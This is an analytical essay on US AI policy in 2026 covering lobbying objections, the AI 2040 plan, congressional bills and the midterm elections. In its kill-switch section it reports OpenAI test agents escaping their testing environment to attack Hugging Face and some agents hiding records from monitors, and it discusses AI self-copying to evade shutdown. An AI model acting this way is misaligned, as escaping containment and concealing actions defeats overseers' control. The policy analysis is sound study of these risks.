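Critics have suspected since 2023 that AI companies talk about catastrophe to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." In Politico's investigation, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it.

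Some rules do favour large companies over small ones. If a licence required $10 million of legal and technical work, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it, while a start-up might spend everything it had. Altman had publicly asked for licences, but *Time* reported that in the same months OpenAI lobbied the EU to lighten its planned rules for general-purpose AI. This suggests that OpenAI wanted some kinds of regulation much more than others.

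Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources, not start-ups. That is true if the law exempts everyone below a high threshold. Lehane asked for such an exemption in 2026 and said rules should not entrench incumbents. But a start-up that hopes to compete at the frontier would eventually have to cross the threshold, and it would then face the same costs as the incumbents with less money.

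The companies' behaviour doesn't fit a simple version of the objection, that they warn of AI risk to get strict rules that keep rivals out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licences in 2023 because they looked "like picking winners". Frontier companies and their investors have also financed a campaign against politicians who propose strict rules, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted those rules. They may prefer weak rules that reassure the public, which is also a kind of capture, but warning of extinction is a risky way to get weak rules.

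Motives can also be mixed. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more. Hinton gave up a job at Google to warn about AI, and philosophers were writing about the danger before OpenAI existed. Some company executives could support AI regulation for commercial gain, but that wouldn't make the sincere advocates wrong. Legislators can guard against self-interested proposals by asking who would pay for each clause and who would be kept out of the market.

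### The astroturf objection

Opponents on the right describe the alarm as astroturfing, a campaign paid for by wealthy donors and disguised as a spontaneous public movement. After Coxon resigned, Ted Cruz and David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that give to liberal causes and warn about AI. Hindustan Times reports that these groups have some ties to people at Anthropic. Budowich called the demands for regulation "naked political activism", and some of the industry's allies suggested that the warnings were meant to help Democrats.

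Coxon said that the decision to leave was his own. His denial doesn't rule out coordination, since a person who had coordinated would probably say the same, but the posts raised that possibility without showing that it happened. Payments before he resigned, or messages planning the announcement, would be real evidence. Ties between some non-profits and some of his former colleagues are much weaker evidence, because people who worry about AI tend to know each other.

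The objection is stronger when applied to the whole network. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows, gave Georgetown's main centre on AI policy $97 million in two grants, and gave $5.2 million to the organization behind the statement on extinction. A senator who heard from a fellow, a think tank and a campaign group might think they were three independent opinions, even though one funder had supported all three. Officials therefore have good reason to ask who funds the people advising them, although Levine said that many of the people Open Philanthropy funds don't share its concern about catastrophe, and the Georgetown centre said that it chooses its own research.

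Money can help spread an opinion that people sincerely hold. Nobody needed to pay Hinton or Bengio to be worried, and donors could not have arranged for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. ControlAI makes it easier for constituents to send emails, but the constituents are real. The same distinction between funding and sincerity applies to Budowich, whose own group planned to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda.

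Cruz seems not to have found the suspicion decisive, since he was still hoping to win support for Klobuchar's AI safety bill that week.

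## Which recommendations survive

Most of the AI bills that members of Congress promoted in September 2026 predated the alarm. Lieu and Moran had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, and a draft of a much longer bill on frontier AI had been circulating since June. This fits Kingdon's view that ideas compete for years before politicians need them, and that specialists have usually rejected most of them by the time a policy window opens.

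### How specialists select proposals

Kingdon compared the policy stream, in which specialists rework one another's ideas, to the primeval soup in which life may have begun. Wholly new ideas are rare, and most proposals put familiar parts together in a new way. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* he named five things that help a proposal survive:

- Technical feasibility: specialists believe it would do what its sponsors claim, and that someone could administer it.
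- Fit with values: it matches what specialists and decision-makers already think government should do.
- Tolerable cost: the budget can bear it.
- Public acceptance: its advocates expect voters to go along with it.
- Political receptivity: they expect enough elected officials to go along with it too.

The last two are guesses about how other people will react. A specialist who expects politicians to reject an idea may drop it before any politician considers it.

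The criteria are easy to misuse, because anyone can conclude that a law fitted prevailing values just because it passed. They are more useful for proposals that have not yet been decided.

An idea that fails at first may succeed after what Kingdon called softening up, in which its advocates spend years getting people used to it through speeches, papers, hearings and bills they don't expect to pass. One of his cases was a charge for using American rivers and canals. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had wanted barge companies to help pay for the waterways they used for free, but Congress refused for almost forty years. In 1978 the companies badly wanted a new lock and dam at Alton, Illinois, and Congress approved it together with a tax on their fuel.

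In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who specializes in AI, similarly described this later as a "messaging amendment" meant to start a conversation, and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House (MeriTalk's *Obernolte*). The Senate removed it almost unanimously. His explanation conveniently plays down the defeat, and the episode may have hurt his cause overall, since opponents of preemption were well organized when he came back with a narrower version.

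### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a far more ambitious attempt to get officals used to an idea. It came out on 9 July 2026, and in their announcement its authors called it the least bad plan they knew of (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*). In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040.

Under the deal, companies in several countries keep improving their AI models, but slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends making all AI research public, so that each government can see what the others' companies are doing and enforce limits on it. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which makes it harder for any one of them to end up in charge of the world. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The name comes from nuclear deterrence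 and implies that each side could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down.

No government had asked for such a plan, but its authors wanted one soon because they didn't know how much time was left. Kokotajlo has reportedly said he hopes its ideas will be in circulation when a president panics. That is a sensible reason to publish early, because a frightened president will want options within days and advisers can only offer those they have heard of.

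The authors chose a scenario because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write down how they would succeed. Writing out their own plan had already shown them that nobody could yet verify a pause. The AI Futures Project gives two other examples. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may discover that they have no idea what it would involve. Retraining displaced workers helped in earlier waves of automation, but in a scenario where AI can do all office work and is learning to control robots, the AI may also learn the jobs people are retraining for.

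Legal liability, which Senator Hawley favours, might prevent some careless product launches through the threat of lawsuits, but it offers little help with the central decision in *AI 2027*, whether to slow down when a Chinese rival is close behind. Defenders of liability could reply that they never meant it to solve the whole problem, and the AI Futures Project accepts this.

Passing the test doesn't prove much, as the project also accepts. A construction firm doesn't earn a contract just by submitting a blueprint, but the blueprint at least lets the client check whether the building would stand up. A scenario is harder to check because its authors decide how everyone behaves, and they can always have a Chinese leader sign an agreement.

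### The objection that nobody will cooperate

A reader named Csaba Tóth made this criticism on the day the plan came out. He thought the plan assumed that by 2028 political leaders would see AI the way AI safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that can't be separated from relations with China. He wrote that most politicians see AI and China as two different issues. He also asked why a government that frightened of AI companies would make a treaty about them when it could take them over.

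Trump and House Speaker Johnson did connect AI with China in September 2026, so Tóth was wrong about them. But they used the connection to argue for going faster, which is even less helpful to Plan A.

The authors reply that they are recommending the deal, not predicting it. They set it in 2029, after the next presidential election, and also describe four other plans that correspond to less cooperative American responses. Verification is meant to reduce the need for trust, since two governments that expect each other to cheat can still sign an agreement if each can catch the other. This answers the charge of naivety fairly well, but it doesn't show that either government would accept inspectors.

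Plan A has a discouraging precedent. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The American government presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, rejected it. The International Atomic Energy Agency revived international inspection in 1957, but in a much weaker form. Governments could likewise ignore the deal in Plan A and later adopt part of it.

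The plan met Kingdon's criteria poorly in late 2026. Much of the verification technology didn't exist. Publishing all AI research conflicts with both trade secrecy and the wish to stay ahead of China, and a ten-year delay would postpone any benefits superintelligence might bring to medicine or growth. A crisis could quickly change what politicians and voters will accept, but it could not produce working verification equipment in a week, so early work on verification would help most.

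### Four proposals in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

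The bill's definition of superintelligent AI is a weak point. A summary described in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines it as any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit that description. The press release instead requires AI to exceed human performance across most domains. It also includes any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, an ability a regulator would have to test for without letting the system demonstrate it.

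The AI Kill Switch Act would require much less. Companies with the most powerful systems would have to be able to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call reported that Moran said the problem called for "achievable policy".

The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, falls between these two. It grew out of a 269-page draft that the pair released in June, which up to eight House committees would have had to consider. They split up the draft, and 11 of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act contains the safety rules and applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to publish information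 about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and let outside auditors examine them.

The proposal for auditors is an example of Kingdon's recombination. The non-profit Fathom had developed the idea of licensed private organizations that compete to check AI companies. The June draft combined this idea with disclosure rules like those in California and New York, and put an existing Commerce Department office in charge. It required an audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

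A Trahan aide said the final bill would make companies take whatever steps auditors thought necessary to reduce catastrophic risk (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). Fathom (2026) praised the bill introduced in July but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Auditors could therefore find a serious weakness well before the government could make the company fix it.

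Preemption has been more contentious than the audits. The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI. The July bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Companies want a single set of rules. One of their trade groups, CCIA, claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

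On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed turning the clause into a federal floor, which would override only weaker state laws. It may be hard to tell which laws are weaker, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. If federal law required a brief incident report within three days and a state required a detailed one within 15, each would be more protective in one respect, and a court might have to decide whether the state law was weaker.

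The fourth proposal never became a bill. In early September, senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were discussing a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes. They were also considering letting the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and stopping states from enforcing some of their laws (Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Three days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* reported that the commerce secretary might get power to demand evidence of reasonable precautions and to send in government auditors, though it was unclear what "reasonable" meant.

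On 10 September it looked as if senators might introduce the bill the following week, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. A day later they were disagreeing about how far it should go, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that a committee could not take up a bill until after the election at the earliest. In November he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

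None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Technical feasibility | Fit with lawmakers' values | Cost | Likely acceptance | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Low: hard to define, and hard to enforce abroad | Poor for those who put beating China first | Very high if AI would have brought large benefits | Some polls favour a ban; most Republicans don't | Long odds when introduced |
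| AI Kill Switch Act | Fairly high for hosted models | Good: keeps humans in control without slowing research | Low until someone uses the switch | Sponsors from both parties | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | Moderate: needs skilled auditors who barely exist yet | Good on audits, divided on states' rights | Moderate for large developers | Depends mainly on preemption | In House Energy and Commerce; Trahan rewriting it |
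| Klobuchar-Cruz talks | Unclear until someone defines "reasonable" | Good on weapons, less certain on loss of control | Depends on the auditors' powers | Senior senators from both parties, but a reluctant president | No agreed bill |

Judging by the table, the Kill Switch Act should have advanced most easily, but it was still in committee after four months. A proposal that meets Kingdon's criteria gets onto the short list, but no one is required to schedule a vote on it.

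### Would the kill switch have covered Hugging Face?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Reason wrote of serious concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the draft's date means that any haste was in linking the bill to the incident.

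The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would cover a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. The department could then order it to limit or shut down the system. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. OpenAI was earning $20 billion a year in late 2025. At that rate, the smaller fine would be less than 4 percent of a day's revenue and the larger one more than a third.

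If the law had been in force that July, Homeland Security could have given an order only after finding that a covered incident had occurred. The draft limits covered incidents to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had been running this kind of test, so it could have argued that the law didn't apply.

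The department would have had a good answer, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left that environment. However, the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have said that its evaluation was still going on when the agents reached Hugging Face.

Even if the department had won that argument, it would have needed to show that the attack was one of four kinds of incident:

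- Sabotage of an instruction to shut down, which nobody has reported in this case.
- Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Hugging Face reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, which is probably far short of that.
- An AI concealing what it is doing from a system that monitors it. METR did find some agents hiding records, on a small scale.
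- Loss of control, meaning that an AI pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

The last two seem to fit the attack reasonably well, which makes the exclusion for testing the main obstacle.

Another difficulty is that one of the models had not been released, so it had no customers or revenue from the year before. The company might still be covered if officials treated all its models as a single technology. The draft lets the department update its definitions of covered companies and technologies every year, which could close the gap for unreleased models. It doesn't let the department update the definition of an incident, so closing the gap for tests would probably take an act of Congress.

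Excluding tests makes sense as a general rule. Companies provoke dangerous behaviour in the laboratory to find it before customers do. If each discovery counted as an emergency, they would have a reason to look less hard. The drafters seem to have assumed that the effects of a test stay inside the test environment, which proved false in July. A single sentence could fix this by covering any test in which a system gets out of its intended environment.

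The sponsors had two days to write that sentence and didn't. They had reason to hurry, since reporters were calling about the attack that week and might not have been a month later. A committee could still correct the bill before a vote, but none had taken it up, and in late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether it would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. That incident had become the strongest argument for the bill. Members who voted for it for that reason might be surprised to learn, after a second attack of the same kind, that the department's lawyers weren't sure they could act.

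The AI Futures Project's test would have revealed the problem, because anyone who wrote out the July attack hour by hour, with the law in force, would have reached the question of testing almost immediately.

### Better, or only easier

Of Kingdon's five criteria, only technical feasibility concerns whether a proposal works. The other four concern how much resistance it will meet, and none of the five covers whether it is adequate to the problem. A kill switch that works perfectly would still be useless against an AI that copies itself elsewhere before anyone uses the switch. So the survival of modest measures is poor evidence that they are the right ones.

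The smaller recommendations may be better for other reasons. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps because nobody can foresee all the effects of a large one. Officials who change a little at a time can see what went wrong and correct it. An unnecessary incident report wastes some staff time, whereas an unnecessary ten-year delay could lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented. But Lindblom's method works only if people survive their mistakes, and the forecasters' central claim is that nobody could correct a loss of control over superintelligence.

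Advocates have to weigh how much a proposal would reduce the danger against how likely it is to be adopted. Suppose Plan A would remove 80 percent of the danger and has a 2 percent chance of adoption, while an audit law would remove 5 percent and has a 50 percent chance. The audit law then has the larger expected reduction, 2.5 percentage points compared with 1.6. If a severe crisis raised Plan A's chances to 10 percent, its expected reduction would rise to 8 points. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how people with the same fears can sensibly work on very different proposals. Someone who expects a crisis that governments survive and respond to should spend more time on Plan A.

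The AI measure with the best prospects at the end of 2026 was tighter limits on chip sales to China, which had little to do with the risk of losing control of AI. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, lawmakers were trying to add the limits to the annual defence bill, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Export controls are easier to achieve than a treaty because an agency already runs them and they suit anyone who sees AI as a rivalry with China. They might also make a treaty harder to reach.

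### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Public fear of fallout, which had driven the campaign for a ban, faded once the tests were out of sight. The two superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. A treaty banning all tests followed only in 1996, and it has never entered into force.

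The ozone treaty, by contrast, became stricter. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and three years later they agreed to phase them out. The 1987 agreement required them to review its limits regularly in light of new science, so nobody had to campaign to reopen the question. Industry had also begun to develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas AI companies have no substitute for more capable AI.

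Critics on opposite sides worry that a modest AI law would resemble the test ban. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes the kill switch, told Reason that such rules can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet but no longer try to exceed. People who want much stricter laws fear that Congress would pass one bill and decide it had done enough.

AI safety advocates split over this in June, when they had to decide whether to accept the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill so far but warned that its preemption clause would stop states from gradually tightening their own rules. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thought it was worth accepting anyway, because it would start building the federal expertise that any stricter law would need. Waiting for a Democratic Congress would take time that advocates might not have.

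Those who preferred to wait now have a better bill, but there is still no law. Trahan's version would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, which makes it much more likely to lead to stricter rules than a version that stops states from going further. She may also lose Obernolte's support over the change, which he had not agreed to by the start of December.

Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *AI 2027* centres on this process, but Anthropic had also publicly warned about it in June, so the clause isn't good evidence that the scenario influenced her. Her version would not limit how much computing power companies use to automate their research, as Kokotajlo asked the Senate to do in September. But a government can't enforce that limit unless companies have to report the work, so he would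 need something like her clause first.

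## Political conditions and policy windows

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that was the broadest American measure on AI risk up to that point. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, although the arguments for it had not weakened that day.

### An order that one signature could undo

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests.

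A film may have added slightly to President Biden's concern about AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that at Camp David Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found "plenty more to worry about". But Biden was already concerned, having dropped in on a White House meeting with AI executives two months before the film came out.

Biden could act within a year of ChatGPT's release because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. That also meant Trump could revoke the order on his own, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it. If the reporting duty had been in a statute, both chambers would have had to pass a repeal bill, and 41 senators could have blocked it.

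Some of the work outlasted the order. The Trump administration kept the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican co-wrote, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The reporting requirement ended. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule only in September 2024, and it never took effect.

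### Mood, interests and turnover

According to Schiff, the three parts of Kingdon's politics stream (public mood, interest groups and turnover in office) affect how receptive officials are to the problems and proposals that others bring them.

Kingdon used "public mood" to mean what officials sense from letters, meetings and the press, which may differ from poll results. Politicians look at which organized interests support and oppose a proposal before they back it. If those groups disagree, politicians have to consider what they would lose by siding with one of them. Turnover in government brings in people with other priorities and removes some who had been blocking a subject. Kingdon thought that a change of mood combined with an election could push a subject up the agenda even if interest groups objected. He found those groups better at stopping or altering a proposal than at getting a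 new subject considered.

Politicians in this stream also reach agreement mostly by bargaining, whereas specialists try to persuade one another. Many politicians join a coalition because they get something in return.

### How windows open and close

Some policy windows, such as elections, budgets, the annual defence bill and the renewal of expiring laws, occur on known dates, so advocates can prepare years ahead. Other interest groups can do the same, and they all compete for room in the same bill. Other windows open unexpectedly, after an accident, a scandal or a resignation.

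Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close. Officials may act, or do just enough to feel that they have dealt with the problem. They may fail and decide not to spend more time on it. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or the people who were receptive may leave office. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal.

In September 2026 the main difficulty was a shortage of time, both in the Senate and in the House, which had four working days left. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. Senate Republicans held a policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and several said afterwards that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

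The leaders also saw no reason to hurry. Johnson said that warnings of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and Trump called the issue a "hoax". John Thune, the majority leader, who decided what the Senate voted on, was still working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar but wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction".

Everett and Gold reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for his own kill-switch bill. This procedure saves days of debate, but any one senator can block it. His bill would leave the companies in control of the switch. He thought a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably also in the lame-duck session, the few weeks after an election when the old Congress still meets.

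The White House then offered a voluntary accord as a substitute for legislation. Johnson had told reporters that he and Trump were summoning AI executives, and six companies signed the accord on 29 September. Members of Congress could then cite it when voters asked what Washington was doing about AI.

In Nicole Herweg and colleagues' two-stage version of Kingdon's theory, an agenda window opened that month, but no decision window followed because the people who schedule votes didn't change their minds.

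### Who arrives in January

According to Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the November 2026 election, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Hakeem Jeffries is in line to replace Johnson as speaker when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Several of the newcomers have worked on AI policy or campaigned on it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, won a seat in the House. His plans, according to Crowell & Moring, include independently verified safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and AI that designs more capable AI. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

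Democrats are also planning investigations, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Congress would issue. A president can obstruct this part of their agenda least, because a committee chair can hold a hearing without Republican votes or the president's signature. A committee with subpoena power could demand records of the OpenAI incidents that METR didn't get to investigate, though OpenAI might fight the subpoena in court.

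More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened and tell the rest of Congress. If it explains the next incident within days, it might prevent a delay like the one after the Hugging Face attack, although its members could disagree about what the incident meant.

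### What the voters were voting about

Democrats can point to the NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but it is less clear what those voters wanted. Reporters even describe the question in different ways. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report the two parts of the figure, 23 percent for "crucial" and 33 percent for "major", as answers about data centres alone.

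Voters are clearly hostile to data centres. Lundry (2026, *Data Center Doldrums*) counted 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. Other trackers counted 41 measures and found the same single exception, in Harwood, North Dakota (Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the council's decision to rezone the land, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

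Support for restrictions averaged 76 percent where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent where it didn't. Developers lost by wider margins in votes on a particular project than in votes on a temporary pause. These were different towns, so the wording may not explain the gap, but the pattern suggests that people were thinking about a building near their homes. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see.

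That may give too much weight to bills. In August 2026 two or more survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives their results:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as heavy water use | 28% |
| Harm to quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
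| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Catastrophe isn't a separate category, but it could be included in the 13 percent, along with dislike of chatbots and of billionaires. If 13 percent of the 56 percent in the exit poll also had AI itself in mind, they would be about 7 percent of voters, and only some of those would be worried about extinction. This estimate is rough because the two polls asked different people different questions, and the August survey came before Coxon's resignation.

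People who wanted the election to be about AI safety described it similarly. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for voters' fears of losing their jobs to AI, for rising energy prices and for the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". He doesn't mention loss of control in the remarks they quote, though he had good reason to.

In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from the days before the election, 48 percent of people who had voted or planned to said they thought of their ballot as a vote against Trump. Among registered voters, 48 percent named the cost of living as the issue that would decide their vote, while 42 percent called limiting data centres very important or the most important issue, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). These figures suggest that the election was not mainly a referendum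 on AI, as one investment analyst told Reuters it appeared to be, though concern about data centres may still have swung close races.

So Congress has a fairly clear mandate to act on data centres but not much of one to prevent an AI catastrophe. A politician who supports rules for frontier AI can reasonably tell colleagues that voters won't punish them for doing the same, though she can't show that voters asked for the rules.

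### Agreement that doesn't turn into pressure

Four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down, according to polling cited in Rob Wiblin's *The Congress that could decide AI*. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants much stricter regulation, so he has a reason to choose polls that suit him, but gaps that wide probably don't come from question wording alone.

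People can hold an opinion without acting on it, and politicians respond mainly to opinions that might lose them votes. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in the spring of 2026, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living. The staff were right about the ranking, and Wiblin himself thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

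In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined why AI had produced so little political conflict when it worried so many people. In their preregistered survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, most respondents knew little about AI and automation, expected them to be bad for jobs, and wanted governments to step in. The researchers then showed people competing political accounts of the economic effects and offered them real Change.org petitions to sign.

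The accounts moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action. Support for the most extreme petitions also fell. The researchers think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to make AI a bigger issue, since a politician who campaigns on it may persuade people but end up with fewer active supporters. The cause is unclear, but a political account may make AI look like another dispute between parties.

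Eight months after that paper appeared, large majorities voted against data centres. The two results are compatible because voters in Wilmington were already at the polls and could vote no on a particular piece of land. People worried about AI and jobs have nothing so specific to vote against, and those worried about superintelligence have even less. The experiment also covered only AI's economic effects, so a story about extinction could affect people differently.

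*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the AI industry's political groups struggled to turn their money into victories. After these results, politicians who saw how much one of the groups spent against Alex Bores may be less afraid of similar threats.

### Counting the votes

A majority in both chambers of Congress isn't enough to pass a law that the president opposes. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes. If the president vetoes the bill, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

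| Step | Votes needed | Democrats from January | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

An AI safety bill could get sixty votes in the Senate. Four Republican senators have publicly worked on some kind of AI safety bill: Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune. But they would all have to accept the same text, and they have wanted different things. Hawley wants the Energy Department to test advanced models, while Kennedy wants companies to keep control of the off switch. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes a light-touch approach and won't accept a weak federal standard that overrides state laws, and any Democratic vote lost would have to be replaced by a Republican one.

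Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Republican senators and more than a sixth of House Republicans to vote against a president of their own party. Trump's public statements on AI rules have been hostile, though he could change his mind. Wiblin guesses that persuading Trump, or getting enough Republicans to override him, would take another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

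The Senate may already have a veto-proof majority on data centres. On 9 November, six days after the election, it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would speed up federal permits and protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres. Senators from both parties had introduced the bill in September. Voting to begin work on a bill is much easier than voting to override a veto, so 73 supporters now wouldn't guarantee 67 later. Still, the Senate took up household electricity costs within a week of the election, after not taking up frontier AI all autumn.

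Even when Congress lacks the votes to override a veto, it can make the veto harder to use by putting a measure into the annual defence bill, since the president then has to reject the whole bill to stop it. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Senators can also hold up the president's nominees for AI-related jobs. Wiblin recommends both methods but doubts that they could produce rules strong enough to slow AI companies down.

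### How a scandal helped the chip bills

The defence bill of 2026 is a good example of coupling. Officials had worried for years that China would train powerful AI on American chips, and a proposal was ready. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, had got his restrictions on chip sales into the Senate's version of the bill.

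Inclusion in one chamber's version of the defence bill doesn't guarantee that a measure will become law. The year before, Banks had championed a bill to let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the defence bill.

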